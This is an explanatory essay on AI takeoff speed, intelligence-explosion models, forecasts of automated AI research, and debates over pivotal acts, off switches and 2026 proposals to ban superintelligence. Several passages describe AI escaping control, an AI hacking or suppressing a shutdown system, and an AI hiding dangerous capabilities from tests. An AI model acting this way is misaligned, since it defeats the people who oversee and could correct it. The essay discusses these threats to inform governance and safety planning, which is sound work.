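Theft could erase even that lead, and with it the time a company hoped to use for safety tests. Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI companies' security is too weak to keep their models and research secrets from China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) agree in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that is a better researcher than any human, and perhaps the model itself.

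### How AI could speed up AI research

A hard takeoff could still follow from today's steady progress if AI took over the work of improving AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected this to happen eventually, but they disagreed about what would come before it. Christiano thought AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Judging by evidence from Anthropic, AI is now mediocre at improving itself.

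Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work. AI improves through more computing power and better software. If software normally accounts for 60% of progress and computing power keeps growing as usual, software must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Improving software requires both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, research output grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must work about seven times as fast to improve software 2.7 times as fast.

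Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a four- to ninefold gain in researchers' productivity. She raises the present figure to about tenfold, because researchers have already used up the easiest ideas and need more help to sustain the new pace. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold. These figures are uncertain, but they all imply that doubling progress takes much more than doubling productivity.

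AI progress might accelerate much further even if the supply of chips stayed the same. People call this a software intelligence explosion. The research organisation Forethought has modelled it since 2025. The key parameter in its models is $r$, the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research effort to date doubles.

In the simplest version, AIs do all the research, and making the software twice as good has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. If $r$ is more than 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If it is less than 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AIs' ability to find them, and progress slows. The table shows how much the value of $r$ matters if the first doubling takes six months. The values are illustrative. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good.

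| Value of $r$ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |

Real research also needs experiments, and better software doesn't create more chips to run them on. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore divides the loop into stages. Suppose each doubling of software quality doubles the supply of research labour $a$ times, and each doubling of labour doubles total research effort $b$ times. Progress accelerates if

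$$a \times b \times r > 1$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $r = 1.2$, their product is 0.6 and the explosion fizzles out. If better software raises the quality of AI researchers as well as their number, $a$ becomes 2, the product is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

Davidson thinks METR's findings should raise estimates of $a$ a great deal, because a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models produced a large increase in useful labour. They should raise estimates of $b$ somewhat. Some economists had argued that extra labour would achieve little without extra computing power, and a twofold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of that view. A shortage of computing power could still limit progress later, as labour becomes more plentiful. Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs, which require more chips. Davidson raises his estimate of $r$ only a little.

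He concludes that the evidence "still could go either way". He is much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research than that progress will then keep accelerating. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than people can handle.

### Recent forecasts

Many forecasters changed their minds when METR published its assessment on 5 November. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues now expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to do all white-collar work better than top experts.

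Their methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, depending on what they extrapolate. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes. Their forecasting record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, an estimate they later revised to 75%. They now estimate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a contribution that large by November.

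Paul Christiano spent years arguing against a fast takeoff. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover within that year closer to 10% than 1%, and saw "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano would have described in 2016. Gradualism never ruled out a very fast final stage, and Christiano had always given a fast takeoff a substantial probability.

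Others expect more delay. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and says plans should also work if it takes longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance of an explosion driven by software alone within three years. Such an explosion might squeeze ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

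The two forecasts give different dates, but both men think the chance of an intelligence explosion is high enough that the world needs a plan for it.

### What would favour each view

The most direct test of an intelligence explosion would be whether progress speeds up at a company whose computing power is growing no faster than before. If Anthropic's pace rose from twice the old rate to four times while its supply of chips grew as usual, the feedback loop would probably be strengthening. If its staff reported larger and larger gains from AI while the overall pace stayed near twice the old rate, harder problems or a shortage of experiments would be offsetting the gains, as Erdil would expect.

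Tests of research judgement could show how close full automation is. If a model invented a training method as good as one humans had developed but it had not seen, and described its results accurately, that would be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's dates. If models kept failing such tests even as their time horizons grew, that would suggest that performance on checkable tasks is a misleading guide to research ability.

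A new model would support Yudkowsky's view on continuity only if it were far above the trend. At the present rate, public models should reach about 54 hours after another 3.6 months. A jump to 400 hours, nearly four doublings at once, would be hard to explain as ordinary progress. Christiano's original picture would gain support if economic growth rose to 10% or 20% a year while people were still doing much of the research.

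A growing gap between the top two companies would make it more likely that one of them could act alone. Outsiders would need to see internal models to detect the gap, since a company with a large lead might have good reasons not to release its best AI.

Waiting for such evidence is a problem because a fast takeoff and a slower one may look alike at the start. In the table, the first two doublings take twelve months if $r$ is 1 and about ten if it is 2. METR's range for Anthropic's present speed-up, from 1.3 to 3, is far too wide to reveal such a small difference. If $r$ is 2, the remaining eight doublings take less than ten months.

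## Who would act: one laboratory, many institutions or governments

Because a fast takeoff may look like a slow one at first, a group that wants to be able to carry out a pivotal act has to start preparing before it knows whether anyone will need one. Critch's two 2022 posts are largely about this period of preparation. In the first, he argued that a company's intention to shut down its competitors does harm even if the company never gets the chance to act.

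### What the intention does

Critch objected to forcible acts, meaning those that violate or threaten other people's property or the norms of public communication. For example, a company might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to wreck their hardware. It might use a flood of machine-written propaganda to get them legally shut down, or demonstrate a frightening weapon and then bargain. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AGI companies should do such things, and many more who joked about it ambiguously. As far as he knew, none of the leading companies agreed with them.

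A company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Other institutions would notice and stop cooperating with it. As the company grew, employees who had joined to fight outsiders would start to distrust colleagues who sounded like outsiders. Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), adds that the chief executive would have reason to worry too, because an engineer ready to attack a rival for the good of humanity might one day leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

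Rivals would hear about the plan from former employees. They would fear for their property and perhaps for their lives, since an attack on a data centre could go wrong. Each would then have more reason to get to AGI first and less patience for safety work.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows how this fear could start a race. One company is already racing towards AGI, and a second is deciding whether to join. The second company values a catastrophe at −1, winning at 1, and a safe win by its rival at $u$. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if one company races and 30% if both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win. The value of each choice to the second company is

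$$\text{joining: } -0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{1+u}{2} \qquad \text{staying out: } -0.2 + 0.8u$$

| Value of the rival's win | Joining the race | Staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

If the second company expects a victorious rival to destroy its laboratories, the rival's win may be worth nothing to it, so it joins even though this raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If it expects the rival to leave it alone and share the benefits, it does better to stay out. The choice changes when $u$ is about 0.56. The rows differ only in what the second company fears the rival would do after winning, since the technology and the risks are the same in each.

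One of Critch's readers doubted that this fear makes much difference, because companies already have more than enough reason to race. If commercial and national rivalry have already lowered $u$ to 0.3, the second company joins whether or not anyone is planning a pivotal act. Companies have raced hard without announcing plans to attack one another, which supports the reader's doubt. But announcing such a plan could still make a race harder to stop, because the company's rivals would need more reassurance before they agreed to slow down.

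### Who should hold the off switch

Critch agreed that somebody may have to stop unsafe AGI projects. He disputed only the claim that the first company to build a safe AGI must do this itself. He argued that the company can instead show outsiders its evidence and let a legitimate authority act.

He therefore favoured humanity having a means of shutdown, but not AI companies building one. If an AGI escaped onto the internet, or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely, he thought it would be much better to disable the hardware with electromagnetic pulses from non-nuclear devices than to use explosives. But he didn't want AGI developers to own those devices. Similarly, a city needs someone who can cut off the gas to a burning restaurant, but its residents would be alarmed if one restaurant secretly acquired the power to cut off the gas to all the others.

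Some institutions outside the industry have begun to study emergency measures. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) reported in January that RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, had analysed three possible responses to an AI that escapes control. In 2022, Yudkowsky said Critch's proposal sounded obviously impossible in real life, but that he would change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch managed it.

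### A threat to every state

A company's plan would frighten heads of government, among others. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano points out that many of Yudkowsky's examples use overwhelming power for a fairly limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. A company that could do this against every government's wishes could just as easily dictate a new world order. Existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their survival, whatever it promised.

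The company might not be able to keep such a promise anyway. The reader who expected countries to rebuild their GPU factories after an attack thought the company's staff could prevent this only by becoming a world government or taking control of existing governments. The reader doubted that an AI able to do this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one.

Governments might act before the company finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that rapid AI advances could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They expect a state to consider sabotaging a rival's AI project because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain the power to dominate everyone else. A company that solved alignment perfectly would therefore still be a target. *Promoting Stability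 on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to basing peace on threats of preventive attack and favors mutual restraint and assurance, but it also treats superintelligence as a matter between great powers.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world secretly, and how strongly governments would respond. He also thinks anyone who prefers this route to ordinary political influence must be extremely confident about how politics works. He grants that persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival overall, but concedes that politics might have a 5% chance of working, ought to see politics as their main hope.

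### Whether acting alone is more likely to work

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied to Critch's first post with a comparison to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus or other pathogen more infectious or more deadly to study it. The world hasn't banned this research, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations. Yet a ban should be much easier to get than one on dangerous AI, because everybody knows what a plague is and making one isn't enormously profitable.

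Wentworth also thought Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act separately from the years of fear and hostility that would lead up to it. Wentworth replied that he saw the argument but still estimated that a group aiming to act alone is orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how others react to its plans.

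Both could be right, as another invented example shows. Suppose a company that plans to act alone has a 10% chance of getting to try, and half of such attempts end in catastrophe. In the other 90% of cases, its plans only frighten its rivals, which reduces humanity's chance of survival by a tenth. If that chance would otherwise be 50%, the company lowers it to about 46%. If it would otherwise be 5%, the company raises it to about 9%. Even if a joint act by governments were a hundred times less likely to happen, as Wentworth supposed, aiming for one could still be the better choice in the first case. Which choice is better depends mostly on how likely humanity is to survive without a pivotal act, and so partly on the speed of takeoff.

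Governments might also take AI more seriously than virology because, as one commenter pointed out, they want to survive. Dangerous virus research threatens individuals much more than it threatens states, whereas a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the people who make the laws. Another commenter thought a campaign against gain-of-function research might be worthwhile mainly as practice for banning dangerous AI.

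Wentworth later said he should probably lose some credit for his comment, because in the year after he made it the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping work on more capable AI. He added that there was still no ban and that he didn't expect one.

Another reader suggested that the two approaches form a trade-off, in which a group with more political support can manage with a weaker and therefore safer AI. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI, but every realistic plan lies between these extremes. The reader thought a shock such as COVID could change politicians' priorities but didn't expect it to make them wiser. Someone who already knew the regulators and had vaccine factories and trial designs ready when the pandemic began could have got a vaccine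 approved much faster.

### Pivotal processes

Critch allows that humanity may need a drastic change of course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that no single AI could bring one about and still be weak enough to be safe. He takes this as a reason for no single actor to try. He would rather have many institutions each carry out part of the change, an approach he calls a pivotal process.

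Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of electromagnetic pulse emitters can also disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if, for instance, a group of companies designed the emitters and each country decided whether to install them. Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the result would make humanity safe, and admitted that the idea needed much more detail.

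He argued that a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. If one country's emitters shut down a hospital, for example, the others could fix the design before installing their own. He also thought a process would be more practical, since it would cause less alarm and wouldn't require a laboratory of people who think like villains. He didn't predict that humanity would manage to coordinate such a process.

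Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether it would send drones to kill their leaders. He had chosen the example of burning all GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less scary only because it was vaguer, and that nobody could tell whether it actually was less scary until Critch filled in the details.

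Other readers filled in some of them and found problems. One compared the emitters to missiles and asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspicious computer were in China or Russia. Another thought a capable AI could hack the system. The system's software would need huge amounts of data from untrusted machines and regular updates to recognise a rogue AI, and software that complicated probably has weaknesses. The AI could suppress the alarm long enough to shield its computers, or take control of the decision to fire.

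These are good objections to a network that must cover everybody, but they don't show that it would need a world dictatorship. International inspectors already monitor nuclear material in many countries with those countries' consent and without a world government. But inspections haven't stopped every country determined to build a bomb. A pivotal process can avoid coercion wherever governments cooperate, but somebody still has to decide what to do about those that won't.

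One of Critch's readers suggested reducing that problem with a contract, signed in advance, in which AI developers would agree to stop their own projects if the creators of the first AGI asked them to. In return, the creators would promise to treat them well. Force would then be necessary only against the few who refused to sign. In the racing example, a believable promise would raise $u$ from 0 towards 0.8, and the second company would stay out. But the promise would be hard to make believable, because nobody could easily hold the winner to it afterwards.

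Asking governments to act doesn't remove all the danger of one company holding too much power either. Another commenter pointed out that a company with an AGI could influence governments by anything from ordinary lobbying to having its AI secretly run the world. Somewhere in that range, a joint decision by governments becomes a pivotal act by the company.

### MIRI's turn to an international halt

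MIRI now wants governments to act, though its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In 2017 it still hoped that developers would end the acute risk period with a minimal aligned AGI. In 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

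MIRI (2024) now describes its objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it is too late. In a strategy update that year, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution because the obstacles to an international agreement had always been so obvious. By 2023 it had lost much of that hope, and the public had responded to warnings about extinction more sensibly than MIRI had expected. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

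MIRI considered policy efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Yudkowsky's argument in 2021 relied on the premise that people can't stop every dangerous project without a powerful AI. MIRI now mainly hopes that this premise is false, though it hasn't refuted it. It has become so pessimistic about building a safe AI in time that it sees an unlikely treaty as the better option.

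One MIRI staff member dissented from the change in the same update, arguing that MIRI still had the most to offer through research. This person expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by influencing decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation.

In *The Problem*, MIRI calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until researchers can align it. MIRI thinks rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. It also rejects the idea that the right country should get there first, because it expects any country that builds a superintelligence with present methods to lose control of it. Its immediate priority is an "off switch", meaning the laws, equipment and procedures that governments would need to shut down dangerous projects or impose a general ban. Governments would have to track the relevant hardware, confine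 advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on who could order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that people who oppose a ban will still support the switch, because it would also help in smaller emergencies, such as AIs stuck in loops that clog the internet.

Bourgon made the same distinction before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that the world currently lacks the ability to agree on a halt and enforce it, and that building an off switch means creating that ability, not shutting down all AI development.

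MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds two measures to chip tracking. Governments would restrict the publication of methods that let developers build superintelligence with much less computing power, and they would steer key researchers towards safer work. These measures address Yudkowsky's worry that better software will keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs. They are also more intrusive than tracking chips, because governments would be telling scientists what they may publish.

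MIRI brought the idea to a wider public in 2025 with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. MIRI (2025) also published a draft treaty to go with the book, and then a more developed draft international agreement. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. But at the end of that year MIRI said it was only beginning to work out specifics, such as which laws would be needed to require tamper-proof monitoring of chips.

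### Is a treaty a pivotal act?

A treaty that reliably stopped dangerous AI would be a pivotal act by Arbital's definition, although Critch would call it a pivotal process. A treaty that lapsed before alignment was solved would only delay dangerous AI.

A treaty also has to hold when its parties are tempted to cheat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, applies game theory to the race for AGI. According to RAND's newsletter, the United States and China could be in a prisoner's dilemma, each racing for fear that the other will gain a decisive edge. The study suggests that the growing danger of misuse or misalignment could give both a reason to cooperate.

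The racing example can show how good inspectors would have to be at catching cheats. Suppose the racers are now two countries, $u$ is 0, and each country gets 0.5 if neither races. Each gets only 0.05 if both race, but a country that races alone gets 0.6, so each is tempted to cheat. If inspectors can stop a cheating country they catch and leave it with nothing, cheating stops being worthwhile once they have more than a one-in-six chance of catching it in time.

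Suppose inspectors visit each site at random times, once every sixty days on average. They would have a 95% chance of finding a secret project that needs six months to reach superintelligence, so neither country cheats. If the project needs only ten days, their chance falls to 15%, and cheating becomes worthwhile. A faster takeoff can therefore undermine a treaty that would have worked in a slower one. Instruments that continuously monitored chip use would largely solve this problem, provided that someone could act on an alarm within days and the cheating country had no hidden chips.

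Takeoff speed matters even more if a treaty takes effect only when danger is near. Existential Risk Observatory's *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty that would let its members continue developing AI until it came too close to escaping control, after which they would halt any potentially unsafe training. Countries might sign this more readily than an immediate ban because it restricts them little at first. But their evaluators would have to recognise that point before AI passed it, which gets harder the faster AI improves.

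MIRI's proposal for an early halt is less sensitive to takeoff speed, since nobody would have to judge the last safe moment so exactly. But speed does affect whether the halt is worth its drawbacks. The critic in the discussion of *The Problem* who expected a few years with human-level AI thought those years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Someone who believes this has less reason to give up the benefits of AI for decades. A slow takeoff would leave more time to negotiate a halt, but it could also make one harder to bring about. MIRI warns that AI is likely to become entangled with the economy, so that shutting it down gets more expensive every year.

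### The calls for prohibition in 2026

In 2026 proposals to ban superintelligence reached two national legislatures. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence. More than seventy members of both houses, including fifteen former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also wanted him to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The government said it did not support the bill.

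In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban two weeks later. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and that some violations could lead to twenty years in prison. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill. It was unlikely to pass a Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

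The American bill would count an AI as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive ability, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test is hard to apply because an AI can be better than every mathematician and still be worse than most people at other things. The second is closer to what the bill's supporters fear, but nobody can safely test for it directly, and an AI with that ability might hide it. In a slow takeoff, officials could argue about borderline cases while AI was still controllable, but in a hard takeoff an AI could pass both tests before anyone had applied either. The proposed pause on advanced development would therefore protect against a hard takeoff better than the ban itself.

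After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before their developers could deploy them. If deployment means release to customers, a company could still use an unreleased AI to build a better one, which is how a hard takeoff would probably begin. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, wants governments to step in earlier. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to require a licence before development as well as release, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement.

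He was responding to a week of speeches at the United Nations. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, and the Secretary-General called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

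After these events, Critch's hope that evidence would win over influential outsiders looks more plausible than it did in 2022, but so does Wentworth's doubt that they would then do enough. None of the declarations requires a company to stop. A worldwide halt would need the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and its president opposes one. A ban in Britain alone would leave every foreign company free to continue. The campaigner Andrea Miotti wrote that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). If the first warnings led to little more than declarations, it isn't clear that waiting for a worse warning would be safer.

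### Keeping the options open

RAND proposed a different course in 2026, its "Freedom of Action" strategy. According to the summary by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND holds that nobody yet knows enough to choose a final plan, so the United States should spend money now to keep several possible plans available. RAND describes seven such plans.

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
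| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and the ability to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt that countries can verify |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work, and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
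| Continuity of society | Prepare isolated, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and competition to make AI safe along the way |

Dominance comes closest to the classic pivotal act, but a state would carry it out instead of a laboratory. Preparedness resembles the many smaller measures that Christiano and Kulveit favour. MIRI prefers a moratorium. Yudkowsky asked Critch about countries that refuse to cooperate. Under deterrence, the United States would destroy those countries' AI programmes if it had to.

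RAND thinks the choice should depend on five uncertainties: how close AI is to being too dangerous, whether people can coexist with it, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. Takeoff speed affects several of these, although RAND doesn't list it. For example, a faster takeoff makes a decisive advantage more likely and leaves countries less time to agree on restraint.

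In practice, RAND's strategy has much in common with MIRI's off switch. Both would have governments monitor computing power, develop ways to verify agreements and prepare for an emergency. Unlike RAND, MIRI has already decided which option it wants to use. RAND also wants to secure an American advantage, which could make it harder to persuade China that the monitoring is for everybody's safety. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, also doesn't commit to an option. It advises the United States to focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

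Clark thinks the actual American strategy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Safeguards also take time to build. In the fastest case in the earlier table of software explosions, AI software becomes a thousand times as good in twenty months. If the equipment for verifying a halt took three years to develop and install, a government that ordered it only when that explosion began would receive it sixteen months after the software had improved that much.
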